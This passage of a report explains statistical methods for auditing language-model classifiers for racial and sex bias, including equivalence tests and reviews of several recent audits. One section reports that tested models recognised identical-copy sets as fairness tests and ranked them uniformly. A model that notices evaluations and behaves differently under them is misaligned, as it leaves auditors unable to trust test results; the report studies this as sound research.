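2 × (log-likelihood of the larger model − log-likelihood of the smaller model),

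where the log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the labels. If all four races have the same effect, this statistic exceeds 7.81 only about 5% of the time. That threshold comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each extra coefficient. The single coefficient in the smaller model estimates the mention effect, so the two regressions separate the two parts of the homelessness result.

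Unlike this version of the test, a permutation test does not rely on the regression being correct. The auditor shuffles the four race names within each narrative, keeping all the runs and all three sexes for a given race together, and recalculates how much the flag rates differ. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the differences would be if the names did not matter.

The pain audit used a test of this kind to check whether invalid answers were more common for some groups of patients. The researchers shuffled the invalid answers among the eight groups 20,000 times, within sets of answers to the same case. They found no sign of a difference, but there were so few invalid answers that the test could have detected only a large one.

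An omnibus test does not identify which groups differ or in which direction, and it can miss a gap that affects only one pair. An auditor mainly concerned with how a classifier treats Black and White people should therefore compare those two groups directly. The omnibus test can then cover the remaining races, and comparisons with "unknown" can show the effect of leaving race out. These analyses use the same 1,500 texts, so they require no additional labelling.

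## When is a small effect negligible?

With enough data, almost any effect becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a US appeals court ruling on racial differences in drug test results, gives the example of a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. The departure from 50% is statistically significant, although it amounts to one flip in a thousand.

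Audits of language models can use very large samples because labels take little effort to produce. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on about 2 billion data points. It averages the scores for each entity before running any test, so the sample size is the number of entities rather than model outputs. This makes the p-values more trustworthy, but the auditor still has to judge whether a difference is big enough to worry about.

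### Random variation and a shift in one direction

Relins and colleagues argue that their largest effect, 5.4 percentage points, is likely negligible given how much the labels already vary between runs. This is reasonable for a single narrative, because if a model flags a text in about half of its runs, one label is weak evidence about the person with or without a 5.4-point shift. The argument fails for totals across many narratives, where a shift in one direction adds up instead of canceling out as random variation does.

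For example, GPT-4o was 2.81 percentage points less likely to flag alcohol dependence in a text about a Black person than in the same text with race unknown. Across N texts like those audited, all describing a Black person, it would be expected to produce 0.0281 × N fewer flags than if race were unknown. Random variation in the total grows only with the square root of N. If the labels have an average variance of 0.05, as in an earlier example, the total has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × N).

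| Texts | Expected flags lost | Standard deviation of the total from random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 281 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 2,810 | 71 |

The loss is hardly distinguishable from noise in 100 texts, but in 10,000 texts it is more than twelve times the noise. The standard deviation for 10,000 texts would be only 50 even if every label were a coin toss.

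The expected loss of 281 assumes that all 10,000 texts describe a Black person. If only 3,000 did, it would be 84. The loss also depends on the share of borderline texts, and it is measured against texts with no stated race, not texts about White people. Still, the comparison with run-to-run variation gives no reason to dismiss the effect. Relins and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that small effects could accumulate at scale.

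### Absolute and relative change

The drug test case involved the police department whose narratives Relins and colleagues used. From 1999 to 2006, the department tested officers' hair for drugs. Of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets, 55 were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on White officers and cadets (0.3%). The First Circuit observed that one could describe the gap as about one percentage point or say that Black officers were about five times as likely to test positive.

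The department argued that a gap of one percentage point was negligible under the four-fifths rule, a US government rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. Black officers passed the test 98.7% of the time and White officers 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99. But the ratio of White to Black failure rates is 0.21, so the result depends on whether the rule is applied to passes or failures.

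The court ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to prove at the first stage of their case that the gap was "practically significant". It was enough that the gap was more than seven standard deviations from what chance would produce. Maatman and Riley (2014), writing for employers, noted that other appeals courts disagreed, notably the Tenth Circuit. These rulings concern employment, but an auditor of text classifiers faces the same choice of scale. The next table applies a drop of 2.81 points to different starting rates.

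| Flag rate, race unknown | Flag rate, Black | Share of flags lost | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2% | 6% | 0.94 |
| 25% | 22.2% | 11% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 28% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 2.2% | 56% | 0.44 |

The ratio falls below 0.80 when the starting rate is under about 14%. The Boston audit represented the four vulnerabilities about equally, so the 25% row may be closest to its alcohol dependence results.

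The absolute change is the better guide to workload and the number of people affected. The relative change shows how much the cue distorts an estimate of how common a problem is, so someone who wants to know whether official figures understate alcohol dependence among Black people needs it. An auditor should report both changes, along with the starting rate.

### What a missed or false flag costs

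A difference of one percentage point can be serious when each error is very harmful. According to the First Circuit's opinion in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), nine of the ten plaintiffs lost a job or a job offer after positive drug tests, and the tenth received an unpaid suspension. By contrast, a false homelessness flag in a research project may take up only a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

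*Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports on a November 2025 workshop about testing language models for UK police forces. One participant pointed out that the errors in a 95% accurate transcript could include a confession, while an 80% accurate one might only lack "ums and ahs". The researchers recommend weighting errors by the harm they do.

Weighting the lost flags by harm requires knowing which were correct. For alcohol dependence, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.72 against the human labels. If it found 90% of the true cases, about 60% of its flags were correct. The 281 lost flags would then include roughly 169 correct ones and 112 false ones, if the cue removed correct and false flags at the same rate. Losing the correct flags would hide real cases, while losing the false ones would spare some people a wrong label and save reviewers' time.

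An auditor can replace this assumption with evidence by having people label the 100 base texts. The correct label should be the same in all 15 versions of a narrative, so the versions don't need separate labels. The auditor can then calculate the effect separately for narratives that deserve a flag and for those that don't.

Human review may not correct a shift. Under the screening plan for the Boston narratives, nobody rereads a text that the model labels negative. When reviewers do read a text, they may also follow the model's label. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people choosing job candidates followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time.

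A small effect on scores can also have a large effect on who passes a strict cut-off. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the top 5% of candidates get an interview. Lowering one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation reduces its interview rate from 5% to about 4%, or about a fifth fewer interviews. *Bias in Context*, a meta-analysis of hiring experiments that estimates the effect of such biases on real hiring, likewise concludes that small biases in evaluations have big consequences.

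### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that an effect is negligible. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. In almost all of them, the conclusion was based on a non-significant test.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin, δ, and the test starts from the assumption that the true effect is at least that large in one direction or the other. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests:

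- To rule out an effect of −δ or lower, calculate (estimate + δ) / SE, which must be above 1.645.
- To rule out an effect of +δ or higher, calculate (estimate − δ) / SE, which must be below −1.645.

If both tests succeed, the auditor can conclude that the effect lies between −δ and +δ. Take an estimate of −0.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1 point:

| Margin | Test against −δ | Test against +δ | Conclusion |
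|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.5 (p = 0.006) | −3.5 (p = 0.0002) | Equivalent to zero within 3 points |
| 2 points | 1.5 (p = 0.067) | −2.5 (p = 0.006) | Equivalence not shown |

The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. It extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −2.1 to 1.1, so it fits inside ±3 but not inside ±2. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, and the true effect cannot be both below −δ and above +δ. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence therefore stays at or below 5%.

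An effect can differ significantly from zero and still be equivalent to zero within the margin. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use the interval to reach one of three verdicts. A system passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin, fails if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise gets a verdict of "insufficient information". The next table applies their rule to invented estimates with a margin of 3 points.

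| Estimate (standard error) | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (1.0) | −2.1 to 1.1 | No | Pass |
| −1.5 (0.5) | −2.3 to −0.7 | Yes | Pass |
| −2.0 (1.5) | −4.5 to 0.5 | No | Insufficient information |
| −4.0 (1.0) | −5.6 to −2.4 | Yes | Insufficient information |
| −6.0 (1.0) | −7.6 to −4.4 | Yes | Fail |

An ordinary significance test would detect no effect for the system with an estimate of −2.0, although the true effect could well be −4. It would detect one for the system with an estimate of −1.5, although that effect is almost certainly smaller than 3 points.

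Relins and colleagues report no equivalence tests. Their 5.4-point effect could not pass one with a margin of 5 points, because the estimate is outside that margin. GPT-4o's 2.81-point effect could pass with a margin of 3 points only if its standard error were below about 0.12 points. An auditor could use the released labels to run equivalence tests on the many non-significant effects.

Equivalence tests need a fairly large sample. In an earlier example, labelling each version of 100 texts ten times gave a standard error of 1.3 points. The 90% interval extends 2.1 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero could not pass with a margin of 2 points. By Lakens's formula, if the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 160 texts for a margin of 3 points, 350 for 2 points and 1,400 for 1 point. If the true effect is 1 point, the number required for a margin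 of 2 points rises from 350 to about 1,000.

### Who should set the margin, and when

One way to set a margin is to decide how large a loss of flags is acceptable. If a police force decides that a cue should remove no more than a tenth of the flags for any group, the margin is 0.1 times the flag rate. That is 2 percentage points for a vulnerability with a flag rate of 20%, and half a point for one with a flag rate of 5%. A single margin for all four vulnerabilities would be too loose for the rare ones.

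Researchers can also base a margin on the judgement of the people affected. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, in which patients mark their pain on a line 100 mm long. Researchers treat 9 mm as the smallest important difference because that is when patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same.

Regulators have set some margins. Huang and Hooker take theirs from a draft Colorado insurance regulation, which uses a 5% price gap, and from the 0.80 ratio. They tested the premiums that 34 car insurers quoted for the same driver in different parts of Illinois. After allowing for risk, premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where most residents belong to minorities. The average premium was $370, so a 5% gap would be about $18.50, and all 34 insurers failed. The study compared real places rather than altered texts, but the same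 reasoning applies to audits of text classifiers. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, a firm with too little data does not pass, which gives it a reason to collect more.

Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no practical basis for a margin can instead use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This would be a poor rule for an audit, because a smaller audit would have a wider margin. Lakens also acknowledges that a margin based on one researcher's resources can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone.

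Instead of fixing a margin, an auditor can report the smallest one that the data would support, which would be 2.1 points in the example above. Readers can then apply their own standard. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a study with more than 11,000 paired trials. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin derived from the data only rules out larger effects and does not show that smaller ones are negligible. An effect of 2.1 points would still change 210 labels in 10,000 texts.

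The auditor should choose the margin before seeing any labels, because someone who has already seen an estimate of −2.8 can easily justify a margin of 5. Huang and Hooker require auditors to make every choice in the audit in advance, and Ogbonna and colleagues want police forces to define "good enough" when they design or buy a system.

The group that chooses the margin should include people who don't benefit if the system passes. A vendor has an interest in a wide margin. Participants in the UK workshop also worried that police evaluators might sabotage a system to protect their jobs. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend involving prosecutors, independent experts and affected communities as well as experienced officers. For the Boston labels, homelessness organisations could say how large an undercount would have to be to affect their services, and statisticians could calculate how many texts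 are needed to rule out an undercount of that size.

### A large audit with equivalence tests

Lukk found that language models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests to examine whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

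The study used 12 invented applications or patient files in each field and paired each one with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. Five models (Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked sets of four with ties allowed. Including later additions, the study made 40,726 requests.

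The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men. None of the differences was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Their main test, fixed in advance, was for the reversal in hiring. The difference between formats was +0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to +0.17). The researchers acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported.

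The equivalence tests are more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's published effects, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. For each comparison between Black and White applicants, the third column of the next table gives the smallest margin at which the result would pass an equivalence test. This margin is calculated from the published estimates and standard errors for lending and triage, but for the two rankings it assumes an estimate of zero, the most favourable case.

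| Result | Margin | Smallest margin that would pass | Bounded within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.090 points | 0.084 | Yes, narrowly |
| Rating, lending | 0.090 points | 0.070 | Yes |
| Rating, triage | 0.090 points | 0.018 | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring, original sample | 0.067 positions | 0.174 | No |
| Ranking, hiring, enlarged sample | 0.067 positions | 0.052 | Yes |
| Ranking, lending | 0.067 positions | at least 0.077 | No |
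| Ranking, triage | 0.067 positions | at least 0.137 | No |

The hiring ranking passed only after the researchers saw the first result and added 600 sets of applications to the original 150. They disclosed this and kept the addition separate from the 36 planned comparisons. For lending and triage rankings, the study can neither detect nor rule out a penalty of the size Lukk found.

An effect bounded within a small range isn't necessarily zero. Black applicants received slightly higher ratings than White applicants in hiring (+0.047 points) and lending (+0.045). Both 95% intervals exclude zero, although neither result remained significant after correction. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants would fit these numbers.

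The yes-or-no decisions are the most similar to labelling police notes. In hiring, the gap between Black and White applicants was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2), on a base rate of 56%. The researchers set no margin for this outcome, but the interval rules out a gap much larger than half a point. When the models submitted the same decision through a software function instead of as text, the gap was +1.5 points (−1.2 to +4.2). The paper treats the two results as alike, but the second is compatible with a gap of several points.

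The equivalence margins come from another study's findings, not from estimates of harm, so passing the test shows only that an effect is smaller than the one Lukk reported. The tests cover only Black and White applicants, so the other groups have no comparable bound. With only 12 base texts per field, the results may not extend to other applications. The bounds also leave out variation between runs, which can persist at temperature zero. The researchers did not measure whether the models associated each name with a race.

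### Planted disparities

A planted disparity is a known effect that the auditor adds to the data to check whether the analysis can find it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the triage rankings:

| Planted effect | Recovered effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted effect sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. The researchers conclude that the check works for effects of 0.25 or more but not for the sizes in dispute.

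The Boston auditors could do the same by removing the flags from the Black versions of a random 3% of the narratives and refitting the regressions. If the planted effect didn't appear, finding no other effects would mean little. This checks only the statistical analysis, so a model that failed to detect the race in a text would still produce a reassuring result.

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. The estimates had the same signs as the published effects, but both intervals included zero, so the rerun is weak evidence that the set-up could have detected the original pattern.

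### Effects that come from the audit

List position had an effect at least comparable to that of race or sex. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the study does not establish that position matters more. Because position can affect rankings this much, an auditor who presents several texts together has to balance their order.

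The study's most striking race effect turned out to be false. Under reworded rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants (interval −0.42 to −0.22), more than three times the rating effect Lukk had published.

The error came from how the researchers assigned names to applications. To save requests, they used a repeating pattern that paired each application with only some of the names. The applications with Black names happened to be weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications under both instructions, the estimated effect shrank to −0.01. A new run in which every application had equal numbers of names from each group gave +0.01. An equivalence test would not have caught this error, because a biased estimate can have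 a narrow interval.

The models also recognised some of the tests. When a set contained one application under four names, they gave all four copies the same rank every time. Asked in an open question what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did exactly the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed equal ranks and the applications were otherwise identical, so the ties may have nothing to do with race, and such a set can't reveal a preference either way.

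When the four applications differed in quality, the models called the request a fairness test 2% of the time in answer to the open question and 70% of the time when given a list of possible purposes. With the list, the rate was 74% for sets with no demographic contrast, which suggests that the list prompted the answer.

The Boston audit presented one narrative at a time, so the results for single applications are the most relevant to it. When asked the open question, the models described none of those requests as fairness tests, with an upper limit of 2%. When they were given the list of purposes, the share described as fairness tests ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

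## What have audits of other tasks and models found?

Recent audits often find small effects, but not always. An audit of pain assessment found almost no differences between patients across 24 configurations, while an audit of eating-disorder diagnosis found gaps of more than 40 percentage points. The results differ partly because the audits varied in how clear-cut their texts were and how many separate texts they used.

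### Pain ratings and opioid decisions

The broadest recent test is *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by Young and Matthews. Research on American doctors suggested which direction of bias to look for, since minority patients receive less pain treatment than White patients. In one study, half of the White medical trainees surveyed believed myths about how Black and White people's bodies differ, and these trainees judged a Black patient to be in less pain than a White one.

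In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases of their own, and 17 of those configurations on another 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released the month before. For each Q-Pain case, the model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10, decided whether to offer an opioid, and chose a low or high dose. The patient was a man or woman of one of four races, indicated by an explicit label or a first name, and the reference was a White man.

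Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after the study-wide Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The six cases accounted for 672 of the comparisons, and none of those could have a p-value below 0.031. Leaving them out would not have changed the result, because the smallest p-value in the study, about 0.0007, was too large to remain significant even when correcting for only the other 714 comparisons.

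Six comparisons survived Holm's correction over the seven patient groups within a configuration. All six used explicit labels:

| Configuration | Patient | Outcome | Difference from a White man | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 points | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 points | 0.06 to 0.23 |
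| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Opioid offered | +10.3 percentage points | 4.0 to 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black woman | Opioid offered | +10.0 percentage points | 3.3 to 17.3 |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.16 points | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Beam | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.17 points | 0.08 to 0.27 |

Chance could explain the number of these results. The Q-Pain cases produced 102 families of seven tests, and under Holm's procedure each family has up to a 5% chance of containing a false positive, so about five families could contain one. The six results fall in five families. Chance explains their direction less well, because false positives should be spread across all seven groups and go both ways. With explicit labels, Black patients also received higher average pain ratings than White patients in 15 of the 17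 configurations, though the typical gap was only 0.03 points. A slight upward shift for Black patients is plausible, but the effect in any one configuration needs to be replicated.

The audit rules out large differences in pain ratings more firmly than differences in opioid decisions. All 238 differences in Q-Pain ratings were equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point. For opioid offers, 229 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were equivalent within 5. For high doses, 222 were equivalent within 10 points and 118 within 5. In many configurations, the data therefore cannot rule out an effect on opioid decisions as large as the largest one in the Boston audit.

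Some of the bounds are also less reassuring because nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid in at least 95% of responses about the White man, which left almost no room for a higher rate in any other group. The clinician's reference answer in all 50 cases is to offer a low dose, so the set can't show whether a model is more likely to refuse an opioid to some patients than to others when refusal is correct.

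In a pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and the four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. The copied answers could not show a disparity in how the models assessed pain. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb.

Recommendations varied much more between configurations than between patients. For the White man with explicit labels, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. When another provider served the same Gemma model at higher numerical precision, high-dose recommendations rose by about 25 percentage points. The serving software also changed, so precision may not be the cause, but a result for one copy of a model can't be assumed to hold for another.

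### Six other designs

The next table sets out six audits that reported effects of some kind. The last one examined summaries instead of labels or scores.

| Task | Base texts or images | Models | Cue | Reference | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental recommendations | 705 X-rays | 3, tested in March 2026 | Stated race and sex | White; male | Bonferroni, over five outcomes |
| Scoring job applications | 801 applications | 8, from 2023 and 2024 | Names, titles and pronouns | White; male | None reported |
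| Emergency triage | Up to 190 patient records | 7, mostly from 2024 | Stated race and sex | None; tests compare all groups | Bonferroni |
| Eating-disorder diagnosis | 3 ambiguous narratives | 10, tested from October 2025 to February 2026 | Stated race and sex | White; male | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Stance detection | 339 posts per dialect, with no altered versions | 5, from 2024 or earlier | Dialect | Standard American English | None reported |
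| Summaries of public comments | 182 comments | 8, up to Gemini 3.0 Flash | Names and occupation | White; male; financial analyst | Holm-Bonferroni |

### Small shifts in dental advice and hiring scores

The dental audit found some of the smallest effects. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave each X-ray to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same written case, a 42-year-old with intermittent pain in the back teeth. They changed only the race and sex fields.

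The models scored the proposed treatment from 1 (monitoring) to 5 (extraction or surgery). GPT-5.4 scored it 0.052 points higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients, and Gemini scored it 0.026 points higher for Black patients than for White patients. Claude rated the prognosis 0.055 points worse for Black patients, also on a five-point scale. Moving 5 in every 100 recommendations up one level would raise the average score by 0.05 points.

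The researchers corrected for five outcomes, but they tested each outcome for four races and three models, which makes 60 tests for race. These three effects are each at least about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so they would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 60 tests and are probably real. An audit with 705 images can detect effects that an audit with 50 would miss.

The flip counts are harder to interpret. Saravi and colleagues used two controls, one with the race and sex fields marked "Not stated" and one without the fields. Removing the fields changed GPT-5.4's treatment score for 78 images (11%), while filling them in with a race and sex changed it in only 8.2% of comparisons. Each request ran only once, at temperature zero, so we can't tell how many of these changes were random. The differences between races are more reliable because they don't depend on the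 control.

Each model also gave the same advice for most X-rays. In the "Not stated" condition, Claude recommended root canal treatment for 97% of images, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 recommended extraction for 90% and 86%. If a model's advice hardly changes with the X-ray, its advice may also change little with race, so the small effects may not carry over to a system that reads X-rays well.

Gaebler and colleagues also found modest effects when models scored applicants to teaching jobs from 1 to 5. Most models rated women somewhat higher than men, and rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat higher than White applicants. The paper gives the effect sizes only in a chart, whose axis runs from about −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

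The researchers ran their further checks on GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, or told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidance. They also suspected that the model might be tailoring its scores to the school district, which is racially diverse, but the differences remained when they replaced it with a mostly White district in West Virginia.

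The models' failure to recognize race and sex from names is unlikely to explain why these effects are modest. Gaebler and colleagues chose 20 full names per group that strongly suggested a race and sex. When they asked the models to identify the applicant's race and sex, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. First names alone were far less effective cues in the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues.

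### Larger gaps in triage and diagnosis

Some models showed larger differences in emergency triage. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that rated the urgency of real emergency patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It used twelve versions of each patient's record, one for each combination of six races and two sexes.

GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women an average level of 2.38 and White men an average of 3.05, a gap of two thirds of a level. Claude 3 Haiku had a similar gap between the same groups. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of race was statistically significant, but all twelve averages were within 0.06 of one another. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

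The gap of two thirds of a level is between the highest and lowest of twelve groups, so it is larger than the typical difference between groups. White men have the lowest average priority in only three of the seven models, including one tie, although the paper's text describes them as the lowest-priority group in every model.

The models with the largest gaps appear to have averages based on the fewest patients. Urgency levels are whole numbers, so an average over n patients must be a whole number divided by n. The 2,280 versions imply 190 patients, and the averages for Llama, Gemini and o3-mini fit that number. All twelve averages for GPT-4o-mini fit 65 patients but not 190. Those for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet fit 44, 60 and 42 patients, respectively.

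This also weakens a comparison between prompts. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini detailed guidelines and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gap between Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women and White men shrank to less than a quarter of a level. But those averages are consistent with a sample of 129 patients, so the additional patients may account for some of the change.

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) found the largest effects, in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They wrote clear and ambiguous descriptions of anorexia, each preceded by the patient's race, sex, age, income, English proficiency and location. Ten model configurations, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, each had to give a single diagnosis.

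The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time when the descriptions were clear, whoever the patient was. When the descriptions were ambiguous, the models diagnosed depression in 25% of answers about White patients, 62% about Black patients and 71% about Latine patients. The paper describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to receive this diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the rate for Black patients was 2.5 times the rate for White patients.

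The difference between Black and White patients ran in opposite directions for men and women. None of the 720 answers about White women gave a diagnosis of depression, so the average for White patients implies that about half of the answers about White men did. Among men, Black patients had only about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White patients had. The higher overall rate for Black patients therefore comes entirely from Black women, who received the diagnosis in about three quarters or more of the answers about them.

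No familiar stereotype predicts this pattern, and its appearance in the combined answers of ten configurations from five companies is surprising. Accidental differences in the clinical text between groups could produce it. McCalla and colleagues state that a script kept the text identical within each matched pair, and they have released all 1,152 texts, so another researcher could check this by comparing them word by word.

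Even if the texts match, the audit has few base texts. By the paper's description, the 576 ambiguous texts combine 192 patient descriptions with three clinical narratives, one in each of three writing styles. The regression gives each model its own starting level but treats thousands of answers about the same three narratives as independent. A sign-flip test on three base texts cannot produce a p-value below 0.25. The gaps may be real for these narratives, but the narrow confidence intervals don't show how the models would treat other ambiguous patients.

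### Dialect and occupation

Stance detection is closer to labelling police notes, because the model reads a short text and picks a category. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether posts on X supported or opposed Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They compared posts in African American English with posts in Standard American English, using another program to identify the dialect.

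Dubreuil and colleagues measured the gap in how often a model correctly recognised a stance in the two dialects. The average gap, ignoring direction, ranged from 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 9 for Mistral 7B, which they describe as very little bias. Gaps linked to text complexity, measured on other sets of posts, averaged 7 to 20 points.

Chance could explain much of the dialect gap. If the 339 African American English posts are split evenly across three politicians and two stances, there are about 57 posts for each combination. For a model that is right three quarters of the time, random error in those posts alone would create an average gap of about 5 points. The posts in the two dialects also had different authors and content, so even a gap that was not due to chance would not isolate the effect of dialect.

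A model can respond to a cue in more ways when it writes a summary than when it chooses from a fixed set of labels. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, had eight models summarise comments on proposed US environmental rules. They added a name and an occupation to each comment, then compared its summary with a summary of the same comment without those details.

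The commenter's sex had no detectable effect on the summaries, and the effects of race depended on which names the researchers used. Occupation had a consistent effect. When the commenter was a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, the summary was about 1% less similar in meaning to the original comment, and its reading level was 0.7 school grades lower. Differences this subtle would probably not show up in a yes-or-no label.

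Kim and colleagues interpret the result as an effect of socioeconomic status, but they used only one occupation at each level, which leaves the same ambiguity as using one name per group. The job title can also affect the reading level directly. "Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three, so a 100-word summary that repeats the title once would score about a third of a grade higher for the analyst on the standard reading-grade formula. The occupation effect stayed the same when the researchers analysed each name separately, but this follows from the design because every name appeared with both occupations. Using several occupations at each level would be a stronger test.

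### Why the results differ

Ambiguity is the best-supported explanation because the eating-disorder audit tested it within one study. The same models read the same patient descriptions, and demographic differences appeared only when the clinical evidence was unclear. The pain pilot is consistent with this, since a stated rating left nothing to interpret. The explanation also fits the arithmetic of log-odds, in which a cue has the most effect on borderline texts.

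Newer models are not reliably less sensitive to race and sex. Young and Matthews argue that training models to follow instructions may have removed the most direct bias in pain assessment. Q-Pain found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while a later audit of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found none. But Beam, the newest open model in Young and Matthews's panel, produced the largest difference in Q-Pain pain ratings. Omar and colleagues found GPT-5 no less sensitive to demographic labels than GPT-4o.

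The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Reasoning appeared to reduce the gaps in triage, where o3-mini, a reasoning model, showed no significant differences. In the pain audit, DeepSeek's higher rate of opioid offers for Black patients was statistically significant only with reasoning turned on.

Explicit labels may have stronger effects than names, but the pain audit is weak evidence for this. All six of its significant results came from labels. However, the two cues had almost the same estimated effect on how DeepSeek with reasoning off rated Black men's pain. Its ratings were 0.15 points higher with labels and 0.14 points higher with names, though only the label difference was significant.

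Other characteristics may matter more than race or sex. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues in which a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. In police notes, a mention of homelessness could affect the label for substance misuse, which an audit that changes only race and sex would miss.

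Some audits disagree because they use different measures. An earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Those rates can't be interpreted or compared with the pain audit's results without an instability floor, which is how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated with a new random seed. In the pain audit, changing the patient's race or sex typically changed an answer only 0.5 percentage points more often than that floor.

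Several audits found higher scores or greater priority for minority groups than for White people, the opposite of the usual pattern in human decisions. Lee et al. and Young and Matthews both suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but neither tested this. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would test it.

The word "White" could also produce this pattern if models treat it as an unusual description, as Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest. Scores for every other group should then be higher than those for White people. Claude's confidence in its dental diagnoses was higher for all four other groups, which fits this explanation. But its prognosis scores were worse for Black patients and better for Asian patients, and in the pain audit only the differences for Black patients remained significant after correction. The word "White" may therefore explain some of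 these effects, but not all.

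## Can a classifier pass the audit and still treat groups unequally?

A classifier can pass a counterfactual audit and still treat groups unequally. The audit changes only the demographic terms, so it can't detect inequality that comes from the rest of the text. It can also miss effects that cancel out when averaged, and effects that arise only in texts unlike the ones the auditor chose.

### Unequal errors with no effect of the cue

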